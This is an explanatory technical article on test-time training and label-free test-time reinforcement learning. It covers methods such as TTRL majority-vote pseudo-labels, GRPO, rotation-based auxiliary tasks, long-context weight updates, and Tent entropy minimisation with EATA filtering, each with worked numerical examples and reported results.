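# Test-time training and test-time reinforcement learning on unlabelled data

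## What it means to train a model at test time without labels

Test-time training is a family of methods that update a model's weights, the numerical settings it learned in training, on the same inputs the model has to answer. Weights normally stay fixed once training ends, but these methods change them before or while the model answers, without labels (the correct answers). If the update rewards some of the model's own sampled answers over others, the method is test-time reinforcement learning. Most of the evidence on language models comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answering mathematics questions, so the results may not hold for larger models or other tasks.

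In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on the thirty questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024) without their answers. For each question, the model produced 64 complete sampled responses, called rollouts. A program took the most frequent final answer among the 64 as the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although no one has checked it. The program then adjusted the weights to make rollouts ending in that answer more likely, sampled again from the changed model, and repeated the cycle. After training, the average accuracy of a single response on the same thirty questions had risen from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four questions to about twelve.

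### Neighbouring methods and older roots

A model can also gain from extra computation while its weights stay fixed. The standard example is self-consistency voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced. The user prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several reasoning paths, and keeps the final answer that the most paths reach. The model is unchanged when it receives the next question. Ordinary training changes the weights, but it does so before the test begins, using other questions with their true answers.

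| Procedure | Do the weights change? | Training questions | True answers in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency voting | No | None | No |
| Ordinary labelled training | Yes | Other questions | Yes |
| Test-time training | Yes | The test questions | No |
| Labelled training on the test set | Yes | The test questions | Yes |

The setup in the last row can't give a valid test score, but Zuo and colleagues ran it, under the name "leakage", as a ceiling against which to compare the label-free version.

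Researchers don't agree on the terms. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish test-time learning, which stores information from the test inputs in some lasting state, from test-time scaling, which uses more computation and usually stores nothing lasting. Zuo and colleagues instead treat test-time training as a kind of test-time scaling. Niu and colleagues also reserve "test-time training" for methods that prepare a special learning objective during the original training, and call methods for off-the-shelf models "fully test-time adaptation", though the wider sense of "test-time training" covers both.

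Even the wide sense excludes the intermediate results that a language model stores for the text it has already read. These change with every word, but no learning signal drives the change. It also excludes cases where a developer saves users' questions and trains a later version of the model on them, because the running system does not improve. Zuo and colleagues used fixed benchmarks in their experiments and left learning from a continuous stream of data to future work.

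The basic ideas are older than language models. In self-training, a model labels unlabelled examples and then trains on those labels. In transductive learning, the learner sees the particular unlabelled cases it must decide and only has to get those right, rather than find a general rule. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, define adaptation to a whole unlabelled test set as transductive in this sense. By 2022, Huang and colleagues had used majority votes to select a language model's own reasoning for further training. Such earlier work usually stopped after one or a few rounds, whereas the reinforcement-learning versions can take a new vote as the model changes.

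### How one update works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and so to every complete response. In reinforcement learning, this distribution over responses is called the policy. The reward is a number given to a response. For a mathematics question, it is typically 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 if not. A reward that uses the true answer is called a gold reward, and one computed without it, for example from a vote, is called a pseudo-reward.

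Training tries to raise the expected reward, J. The gradient of J gives, for each weight, how fast J would change if that weight rose slightly. One gradient step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that raises J:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient of J

The learning rate sets the size of each step and is tiny in practice. Zuo and colleagues used a peak value of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

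No one can average over every response a model might give, so the program estimates the gradient from samples. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out the usual formula, the policy gradient:

gradient of J = average over sampled responses of (advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the response)

The first factor, the advantage, is the response's reward minus the average reward for that question. The second is the direction that makes the response more likely. Together they make responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The formula doesn't depend on where the reward came from, so it will push a model towards a wrong pseudo-label just as it would towards a true answer.

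Zuo and colleagues used a popular version of this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. An older algorithm, PPO, commonly trains a second network to predict the expected reward. That network can be about as large as the model itself, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out. GRPO drops it and compares each response with the others sampled for the same question:

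A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one response, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in its group. If 8 of the 32 responses in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If only one of the 32 earns the reward, its advantage is about +5.57 and the others get about −0.18 each. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore magnifies the advantage of a response whose reward is rare in its group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong.

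If every rollout earns the same reward, the numerator is zero and so is every advantage. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the version in *OR Else* (2026). When the reward is agreement with the vote, a question on which every rollout gives the same answer provides no training signal, even if that answer is wrong.

GRPO also discourages large changes to the model. It removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its earlier value, and its standard form penalizes drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

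### Choices every method has to make

Much of the earlier work on test-time training concerned distribution shift, in which the inputs a model receives in use differ statistically from those it was trained on. Liang and colleagues mention images from different cameras, road scenes from different cities and scans from different hospitals' machines. In the most widely studied kind, covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input does not. Competition mathematics fits this description loosely at best, since the questions may simply be too hard for the model. Niu and colleagues define test-time learning to include cases with and without a shift.

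The designer has to decide which weights to update. Tent, an early method for image classifiers, updates only the normalisation layers, small components that rescale a network's intermediate values. Other methods freeze the original network and train a small add-on, and some update every weight. Updating more weights allows larger corrections but also lets a bad training signal do more damage, so Niu and colleagues recommend the smallest scope that can capture the expected change. Even a small scope can require much more memory than plain inference, because computing gradients means storing the network's intermediate values. Niu and colleagues cite a measurement on one image model in which Tent used 5,165 megabytes, compared with 832 for plain inference.

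A separate choice is whether the model adapts to a single input, a batch, everything within one task, or a whole test set. Adapting to a single input lets the model answer without waiting for others, but the training signal is noisy. Adapting to the whole set, as in the AIME case, requires having every question before the model gives its first final answer, so it suits an exam much better than a chat service.

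After adapting to a batch, a method can either reset the model to its original weights or keep the updated ones. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) writes the original weights as θ₀ and the weights after batch t as θₜ. With resetting, each update goes from θ₀ to θₜ. Without it, each update goes from θₜ₋₁ to θₜ, so what the model learned from earlier batches affects its next prediction.

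Resetting the weights confines a mistake to the input or task that caused it, but also discards anything useful the model learned. Keeping the weights lets the model build on what it learned, but errors can build up too, and the model can lose abilities it had before. If the inputs come from different people, the kept weights may also carry one person's information into another's session. Either choice is possible regardless of how many inputs each update uses. Tent, for example, updates on each batch, and its users can choose whether to reset it. Zuo and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark, so changes persisted across the questions of one benchmark but did not carry over to the next.

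### Scoring a model on the questions it trained on

Two measures recur, pass@1 and maj@n. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single rollouts. To calculate it, researchers sample k responses to each question, find the share that are correct, and average those shares over the questions. Zuo and colleagues used 16 responses per question for most of their main results. Maj@n is the accuracy of the majority answer over n rollouts, where "majority" means the most frequent answer, even if its share is under half.

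Pass@1 and maj@n can differ widely. If 30% of rollouts give the right answer and the rest scatter over dozens of wrong ones, the question adds 0.3 to the pass@1 total and a full point to the maj@n total. If 40% are right but 45% give the same wrong answer, the question adds 0.4 to pass@1 and nothing to maj@n. Scores also depend on how tokens are chosen. When Zuo and colleagues took the most probable token at each step instead of sampling, the same model scored 16.7% on AIME before training and 43.3% after it.

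Training on the test questions leaks no labels. The model receives only the text of each question, which any system would also have in real use. The true answers must stay out of training. *CoRE* (2026), a later variant of the method, uses them only for the final evaluation and for diagnosis after the fact.

Gold labels can still influence the result even if no gradient uses them, as when a researcher looks at test accuracy to choose the sampling temperature or decide when to stop. Zuo and colleagues propose monitoring quantities that need no labels, such as the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. They distinguish these from label accuracy (the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct) and reward accuracy (the share of rollouts whose pseudo-reward equals the gold reward), which require gold labels to compute.

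Even a clean score after test-time training measures something narrower than an ordinary benchmark result. The 40.2% is the score on thirty questions after training on those same thirty, and by itself it does not predict how the changed model would do on other questions. Shafayat and colleagues tested performance on separate competition sets after training without labels on large problem collections, including one of 17,398 problems. They also trained on the test set itself and compared maj@32 before and after. Voting is the more demanding comparison for test-time training, because majority voting with the original model works on the same unlabelled questions without changing any weights.

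### Where the signal comes from

Without labels, a method can get its training signal from three internal sources. The first is the input itself, which can supply a task with a known solution, such as restoring a hidden part of an image or predicting the next word of the prompt. The second is the model's confidence, which training can increase by lowering the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The third is agreement, either among several sampled answers or among predictions for altered versions of one image. Confidence and agreement both come from the model's own predictions, so neither can distinguish a consistent mistake from a correct answer. Restoring an image avoids this problem, but a model may get better at it without getting better at the task that matters. An external check, such as running a program or checking a formal proof, gives a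 result that does not depend on the model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. It can therefore reject a wrong answer that every sample shares, but someone has to build the check, and many tasks do not have one.

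## Learning from the test input itself

A program can rotate a photograph, record the angle, and train a model to predict that angle without a human label. This is an example of self-supervised learning. Test-time training began as a way to apply self-supervised learning to a test input just before the model makes its prediction.

### An auxiliary task on the test image

Sun, Wang and colleagues developed the method for image classifiers in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019). In their Y-shaped network, the lower layers turn an image into features that feed two separate branches. One branch performs the main task, naming the object in the image. The other performs an auxiliary task, predicting how far a program has rotated the image (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees).

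Each task has a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Before deployment, Sun and colleagues train the whole network on labelled images to lower the sum of the two losses. When a test image arrives, the program does the following:

1. It makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image, rotates them, and computes the rotation loss.
2. It takes a gradient step on the shared layers to lower that loss.
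3. It repeats this with fresh copies, for ten steps in all.
4. It runs the original image through the updated shared layers and the unchanged object branch to get the prediction.
5. It restores the old weights.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes, on the assumption that the next image comes from a similar source.

The gains on clean images were small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, a plain network misclassified 8.9% of images. Training on both the main task and the extra task reduced this to 8.1% with the weights fixed at test time, and the test-time steps removed another 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that imitates the original, the error fell from 17.4% to 16.7% with joint training and to 15.9% with test-time steps. Joint training alone accounted for nearly half of that improvement.

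Heavily corrupted images benefited much more. On a noisy and blurred version of ImageNet, a larger image collection, the online version more than tripled accuracy for many types of corruption, though from a very low base. Its accuracy was still rising near the end of a stream of 50,000 images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the online version did better on 13 of the 15 corruption types than a method that had the entire unlabelled test set available during training. Sun and colleagues think this is because the other method needs features that suit both the original and corrupted images, while the online version can forget the original ones.

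### When a step on one task helps another

Lowering the rotation loss doesn't automatically lower the main loss. Write g_m for the gradient of the main loss and g_s for the gradient of the auxiliary loss, both with respect to the shared weights. The test-time step subtracts η × g_s from the weights, where η is the learning rate. For a small step,

change in main loss ≈ −η × (g_m · g_s)

The inner product g_m · g_s multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more.

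Suppose a model has only two shared weights, a and b, both at 0, and its main loss is (a − 1)² + (b − 1)². The loss starts at 2 and its gradient is (−2, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, three possible auxiliary gradients have these effects:

| Auxiliary gradient | Inner product | Weights after the step | Main loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 2 | (0.2, −0.1) | 1.85 |
| (−2, 2) | 0 | (0.2, −0.2) | 2.08 |
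| (−1, 2) | −2 | (0.1, −0.2) | 2.25 |

With the gradient (−2, 1), the step moves b away from its best value of 1, but the main loss still falls because a moves further in the right direction. With (−1, 2), b moves further in the wrong direction than a moves in the right one, so the loss rises. Even the helpful gradient (−2, 1) raises the main loss if the learning rate is above 0.4.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) losses, one small enough step lowers the main loss if the inner product exceeds some positive threshold. Their theorem does not cover the harmful case, where the inner product is negative. But a convex curve never falls below its tangent, so a step in that case raises the main loss at any learning rate.

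The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so Sun and colleagues tested the idea by experiment. Across 75 corrupted test sets, the average inner product correlated with the improvement in error at 0.93 for the standard method and 0.89 for the online one. This is strong support, but for averages over test sets rather than single images. Nobody can check the condition on a new input, because computing g_m requires the true label. A similar alignment between the gradients from majority-vote and gold rewards matters in test-time reinforcement learning.

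An auxiliary task can also fail because it is too easy or has no clear answer. On a set of video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left airplanes at 70.2%, the same as joint training alone. Sun and colleagues found black margins on most of the airplane frames, which revealed the rotation. In other frames the plane was surrounded by sky, and even a person often couldn't tell which way up the picture was.

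### Training on similar text

For language models, the obvious auxiliary task is predicting the next token, since any text supplies both the inputs and the targets. In *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, Hardt and Sun (2023) used the test input to choose which text to train on. They indexed about 210 million training sequences from the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. For each test text, the system retrieves the 50 most similar sequences and takes one gradient step on each, starting with the closest. If a sequence is too long for the model, the system splits it into chunks and takes one step per chunk. It then scores the test text and resets the weights.

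They measured bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Fewer bits mean better predictions. Training on 50 neighbours cut the figure by about 20% overall and by more than 60% on code from GitHub. The largest gains came on kinds of text the model had not trained on before. GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had already trained on the whole Pile, gained less. Training on the closest neighbour last worked significantly worse than training on it first.

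Leakage is a concern because the system found neighbours using the same text on which the model was then scored. Hardt and Sun checked this by retrieving with the first half of each text and scoring only the second half. Bits per byte came to 83% of the original value, compared with 82% when retrieving with the whole text, so the overlap explains little of the gain. Separately, about 4% of sampled validation texts had a near-exact match in the index, and training on a near-copy makes a text much easier to predict.

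Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment on part of the data with 20 neighbours. Bits per byte fell to 51% of the original value on GitHub code and to 68% on European Parliament proceedings. They also reported an improvement for a newer 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematical text, but each test item took about 130 seconds on an A100 graphics processor.

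The method needs no labels, but it needs a large database of relevant text. Both experiments measured prediction, and neither tested whether the adapted models answered questions correctly or wrote code that ran.

### Training on the examples in a puzzle

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) measured correct answers instead. Their main benchmark was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule. The solver gets two attempts to apply the same rule to a new input.

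These demonstration pairs are labelled and only the final query is unlabelled, so training on the pairs is supervised learning from a very small dataset supplied with the question. The ARC results therefore provide little evidence about what a model can learn when no correct answers are available.

The method turns the few pairs into many training tasks. If a puzzle has demonstrations A, B and C, one training task shows A and B and asks for the output of C, another shows A and C and asks for the output of B, and so on. The method also shuffles the order of the demonstrations and transforms whole puzzles by rotating them, flipping them or swapping colours. These changes leave the rule intact. Each puzzle yields up to 250 training examples this way.

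The program trains a separate adapter for each puzzle and leaves the original model frozen. Each adapter is a LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter has about 0.5 million trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Finally, the adapted model solves several transformed versions of the query, and the program reverses the transformation on each answer. The program then votes in two rounds, first keeping the three most frequent answers within each type of transformation, then submitting the two most frequent of those.

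On the 400 puzzles of the public validation set, an 8-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on synthetic ARC-style puzzles went from 18.3% to 47.1%. The higher score includes voting as well as the adapters, so the difference does not measure the effect of the weight updates alone. A stronger model from another team scored 53.0% with the same procedure. Adding a system that writes programs to solve puzzles raised this to 61.9% according to the paper's text, or 62.8% in its results table, about the same as the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles.

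In tests on 80 of the public puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the transformations during training than with the full method. Training directly on single pairs, without other demonstrations in the prompt, reduced the total by 11. Sharing one adapter across all the puzzles reduced it by seven, probably because the puzzles look alike but follow conflicting rules.

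A second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, gives a cleaner comparison because Akyürek and colleagues used no voting there. It covers 27 language and reasoning tasks, and the model received ten labelled examples of each. Accuracy was 50.5% with the examples only in the prompt and 57.8% when the model was also trained on them. The gain was uneven, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions, which requires working step by step.

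The ARC scores are now out of date. Akyürek and colleagues' table already lists 82.8% for OpenAI's o3 model. The original benchmark is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a later version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to work out.

### Next-token prediction on the prompt

A prompt can provide training data without any demonstrations or database. Every token in it is the correct answer to the question of what follows the tokens before it. If the model gave the actual token x_t a probability p, the loss for that token is −log p. The model can then take a gradient step before going on to the next token:

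W_t = W_(t−1) − η × ∇ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

Here W_t denotes the weights after token t, η is the learning rate, and ∇ℓ_t is the gradient of the loss on that token. The gradient is subtracted because the step lowers a loss, whereas the policy-gradient step raises a reward. Researchers had used this procedure for years under the name dynamic evaluation.

Learning from the test input is most appealing for long documents. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Limiting attention to a window of recent tokens keeps the computation per token constant but excludes anything older. Updating the model's weights on the text can preserve some of the information that has left the window.

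Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, point out that ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well as they stand, whereas dynamic evaluation needs weights that predict well after more updates. Their method, TTT-E2E, trains the starting weights W_0 for this purpose. During training, it runs the test-time updates on each sequence and adjusts W_0 to lower the average loss along the way. This requires gradients of gradients, because the updates themselves contain gradients. In a toy model without attention, test-time updates from ordinary starting weights barely helped, while updates from weights trained this way came close to the performance of full attention.

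Two later methods start from existing models and train them further for a shorter period. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reuses a matrix already in the model as the part that changes. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, or TTT-NTP (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026), changes the same kind of matrix but gives it a different target. In all three designs, the changing weights belong to MLP layers, which process each token's internal representation separately and make up much of the model.

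| | TTT-E2E | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | MLP layers in the last quarter of the network | Last matrix of selected MLP layers | Last matrix of selected MLP layers |
| Target of the update | The next token itself | A learned mix of nearby token embeddings, including later ones | The model's internal state at the next position |
| Update at test time | One gradient step per 1,000 or so tokens | One step per chunk, best at 512 to 1,024 tokens | One direct calculation after reading the prompt |
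| Preparation | Training for test-time updates | Further training of an existing model, or training from scratch | Further training of an existing model |

TTT-E2E combines its updates with attention over a window of about 8,000 tokens. The window has to be at least as long as the batch of tokens used for each update, or tokens would leave it before the model had trained on them. The layers that change also have a fixed MLP alongside them to protect knowledge from the original training. For models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 164 billion tokens, Tandon and colleagues report that TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at a context of 128,000 tokens and was 2.7 times as fast. In a smaller comparison at 760 million parameters, the loss was 2.827 with window attention alone, 2.818 with an earlier type of test-time training, and 2.805 with TTT-E2E. Tandon and colleagues describe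 the method as compression, which keeps important information but leaves out many details.

In-Place TTT uses a simpler update. For each chunk, it changes the matrix by

W ← W + η × VᵀZ

where each row of Z is the input to the matrix at one position and each row of V is the target for that position. This makes the matrix's output more like the target when a similar input appears later. Feng and colleagues analyse a case in which a key token appears with a value token after it, and the key then appears again. If the target is the next token, the update raises the model's score for the right value and leaves other scores almost unchanged. If the target is the current token, as in earlier methods, the right value gains almost nothing. The proof assumes that different tokens have nearly perpendicular representations and that unrelated positions cancel out on average. Feng and colleagues report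 improved performance for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Ouyang and colleagues argue that the model's own next internal state is a better target than a learned mix of neighbouring tokens, because it already contains the context the model uses for prediction. At test time, TTT-NTP solves for the matrix change that best maps each position's input to its target, with a penalty on large changes. It uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt and restores the original matrix after each answer.

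They tested it on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that require a model to find and use information in long texts. Averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, scores rose by 3.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.0 for Mistral-7B, 4.1 for Qwen3-4B and 2.9 for Qwen3-0.6B. On LongBench-v2, which asks questions about real long documents, the gains were 5.6 points for the Llama model and 3.7 for the Mistral model. The baselines were the released models, so the gains include any effect of the further training. In a separate comparison with the same data and amount of training, the next-state target beat learned mixes of neighbouring states by at least five RULER points at every length.

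Ouyang and colleagues also found that In-Place TTT did not improve on the released models under matched conditions. This conflicts with Feng and colleagues' results, although the two teams used different training setups. An independent comparison would be useful, since each team found its own method to be better.

Updating in chunks is fast but delays learning until the end of each chunk. *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026) made it practical to train models that update after every token by having a second network predict the gradients in parallel. In a 300-million-parameter model where only the final MLP layer could change, the loss was 2.5733 without updates, 2.5726 with updates every 256 tokens, and 2.5707 with updates after every token. These differences come from one training run per method and are too small to show that more frequent updates matter much.

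### Gradient steps in models not trained for them

Most released models have not been prepared for test-time updates. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tested how plain gradient steps affect such models. The test used attention over 2,000 tokens and took one gradient step per 128-token chunk, updating the last matrix of each MLP layer in the final quarter of the network. It scored each chunk before training on it and reset the weights after each document.

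On long books, the loss fell by 5% to 8% for three models with standard attention. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books. On a subset of 20, its loss was 3.093 with a 2,000-token window and only slightly lower, at 3.091, with the full 32,000 tokens. With the short window and updates, the loss was 2.922, which means the model gave the actual next token about 19% more probability on average than with the short window alone.

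Models that replace most of their attention layers with a compact running memory gained less than 1%. Saka attributes this to the memory already performing a similar update as each token arrives. This is plausible, but the models compared also come from different Qwen releases, so the type of attention may not be the only cause.

The updates did not help the models find facts. Qwen3-4B scored 84% on the 4,000-token version of RULER when it could see the whole text, and 32% when it could see only the last 2,000 tokens. After training on the whole text, but still seeing only the last 2,000 tokens, it scored 31%. On texts of 16,000 tokens the three scores were 81%, 18% and 18%. Training also failed to restore a 27-billion-parameter model's scores on several benchmarks, but that model's loss barely changed, so Qwen3-4B is the clearer test. Saka concludes that the updates teach the model a document's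 style and vocabulary instead of its particular facts.

More training on a fact did store it, but it also lowered the model's score on an unrelated task. After 20 passes over each fact in a set, Qwen3-4B could complete every fact in its original wording but only half when the question was rephrased. After a session of 30 such facts, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of that drop came from answers that no longer followed the required format, but under a more lenient scoring rule the score still fell from 86% to 72%.

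This single-author preprint covers one simple update rule, but it suggests that a lower next-token loss on a document is poor evidence that a model can answer questions about it. It doesn't contradict the TTT-NTP results, because those models had further training in how to store and use the updates.

### Better prediction and correct answers

Even with special training, predicting what comes next is different from answering a question later. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (Kim and Kothari, 2026) gives the example of a key that someone puts in a pantry and later moves to a bedroom. If the next few thousand tokens are about other objects, a model can predict them well without keeping track of the key.

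Kim and Kothari trained models with updatable memories on event logs from simulated worlds, sometimes adding questions about facts that had appeared at least 4,096 tokens earlier. Training on the events alone raised one 760-million-parameter model's score on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts, from 21.5% to 25.6%. With the questions added, it scored 31.1%. They note that general practice at answering questions may explain part of the extra gain. The simulator supplied correct answers for this training, but the memory updates at test time used no labels.

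Next-token prediction on a prompt has a clear advantage over learning from a model's own answers. Its targets are the observed tokens, so becoming more confident in a wrong token raises the loss. But the loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. If a document repeats a false claim, training on it lowers the loss by making the false claim more likely.

The advantage is also limited to the prompt. Once TTT-E2E has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on those tokens too, which trains the model to better predict its own output, including any errors.

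## Learning from the model's own confidence

An image classifier assigns a probability to every class. It is confident when nearly all the probability falls on one class, and training can raise that confidence on any image without a label or an auxiliary task. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) used confidence as its only training signal at test time. Later researchers used confidence as a reward for language models, where it has to be measured over hundreds of tokens instead of a single prediction.

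### How Tent works

Tent's loss is the entropy of the model's prediction:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. With 1,000 classes, H is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it is log 1,000, or about 6.9, when all classes are equally likely.

The method changes only the normalisation layers, which process each feature in two steps:

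x̄ = (x − μ) / σ

x′ = γ × x̄ + β

The first step centres and rescales the feature using its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The second applies a learned scale γ and shift β. An ordinary network uses values of μ and σ saved from training. Tent discards these, computes new ones from each test batch, and adjusts γ and β by gradient descent on the entropy. γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's weights. By default, Tent predicts each batch before updating on it, so each update affects only later batches.

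Wang and colleagues updated only a small share of the weights because the trained weights are the method's only information about the training data. When they updated all the weights, the model never did better than it had without adaptation.

On corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small pictures in 100 classes), the error rates at the highest severity were:

| Test set | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
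|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

More than four-fifths of the improvement in each row comes from recomputing the mean and standard deviation, which uses no entropy or gradient. The entropy steps still lowered the error on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs, from 49.9% to 44.0%. The best result from special training beforehand was 47.4%. The 44.0% error was a record in 2020, though later methods have improved on it.

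Tent also failed on some shifts. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, one pass over the test images reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. Tent did not improve results on CIFAR-10.1, the imitation test set on which rotation-based training had given a small gain.

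### The entropy step with two classes

The reason for both the gains and the failures is visible in a model with two classes. Let p be the probability of the first class and z its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), or equivalently z = log(p / (1 − p))

A positive z means the model favours the first class, and a negative z means it favours the second. The entropy is

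H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to p is log((1 − p) / p), which equals −z. The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Gradient descent subtracts this slope, so with learning rate η the logit becomes

z + η z p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, the added term has the same sign as z, so the step moves the logit further towards the class the model already favours. The step is zero at p = 0.5, largest at p of about 0.82, and very small near certainty.

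Suppose the model gives p = 0.6 to the first class and the second is correct. The logit is 0.405. One step with η = 1 raises the logit to 0.503 and p to 0.62, and ten steps raise p to 0.90. Over those ten steps, the loss on the true label, −log(1 − p), rises from 0.92 to 2.30. The updates don't use the label, so they would be the same if the first class were correct.

When the model adapts to a single image alone, this can change only its confidence in the answer, never the answer itself. It may not improve the probabilities either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.6 are right. For such predictions the average loss on the true labels is 0.67, and pushing them all to 0.9 raises it to 0.98.

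Any gain in accuracy must come from weights that several images share. Suppose three images of the first class have logits of 1.5, 1.0 and −0.2, so the model misclassifies the third, and the only adjustable weight is a shift added to all three logits. The entropy steps for the first two images raise the shift, while the step for the third lowers it by much less because its logit is close to zero. If each update averages the three steps with η = 1, the third logit is −0.08 after one update and +0.06 after two, at which point the model classifies all three images correctly.

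If the third image belonged to the second class, the same two steps would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Further steps would also shift the predictions for every later image towards the first class.

### When confidence tracks correctness

Entropy minimisation helps when most confident predictions in a batch are correct and most errors are made with low confidence. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on corrupted CIFAR-100, and that heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. However, the changes in entropy and loss were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.22 across the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity (a value of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

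Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, tested the connection more directly. They sorted noisy ImageNet pictures by entropy, adapted a model on only some of them, and then tested it on all of them. Adapting on low-entropy pictures improved accuracy more than adapting on high-entropy ones, and adding pictures with very high entropy made the model worse. Before adaptation, the model classified only 27.6% of the noisy pictures correctly, so its confidence was informative even though most of its answers were wrong.

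Early tests of Tent also used favourable conditions. Each batch was fairly large, contained one kind of corruption, and mixed the classes at random. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, examined what happens without these conditions. Part of the trouble lies in batch normalisation, the type of layer that computes μ and σ across a batch:

- If a batch mixes fog, blur and noise, one mean and one standard deviation cannot suit them all.
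- A batch of a few images gives poor estimates of both numbers.
- If the images arrive sorted, say a long run of dogs followed by a long run of cars, the estimates describe the current class instead of the corruption.

Group normalisation and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, so the rest of the batch has no effect on them. *Adapt in the Wild* shows how much this matters on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) gives these accuracies for two common network designs:

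| Network and normalisation | No adaptation | Tent, unbalanced class order | Tent, one image at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch | 36.2% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-50, group | 40.8% | 41.7% | 42.2% |
| Vision Transformer, layer | 43.1% | 45.2% | 40.5% |

Changing the layer type prevents the worst drops in accuracy but leaves Tent with little or no gain. It also doesn't remove the bias towards the class the model currently rates most likely. In the 2023 experiments, a group-normalised network adapted well to moderate noise, but under severe noise it began to assign every image to the same class. As this happened, its gradients jumped in size and then fell almost to zero. By then the entropy was very low, so changing back would not have reduced the loss.

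### Filtering the images and the updates

The 2022 method, EATA, skips images that are likely to do harm. It gives each image x the weight

S(x) = exp(E₀ − E(x)) if E(x) < E₀ and the prediction is unlike the recent average; otherwise 0

E(x) is the entropy of the prediction and E₀ is a threshold, which later experiments set at 40% of the maximum entropy, or about 2.76 for 1,000 classes. An image with an entropy of 1.0 gets a weight of 5.8, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 gets zero. The program also keeps a moving average of the predicted probabilities and computes its cosine similarity with each new prediction. If the two are too similar, the program skips the image because it would add little, which saves a gradient computation.

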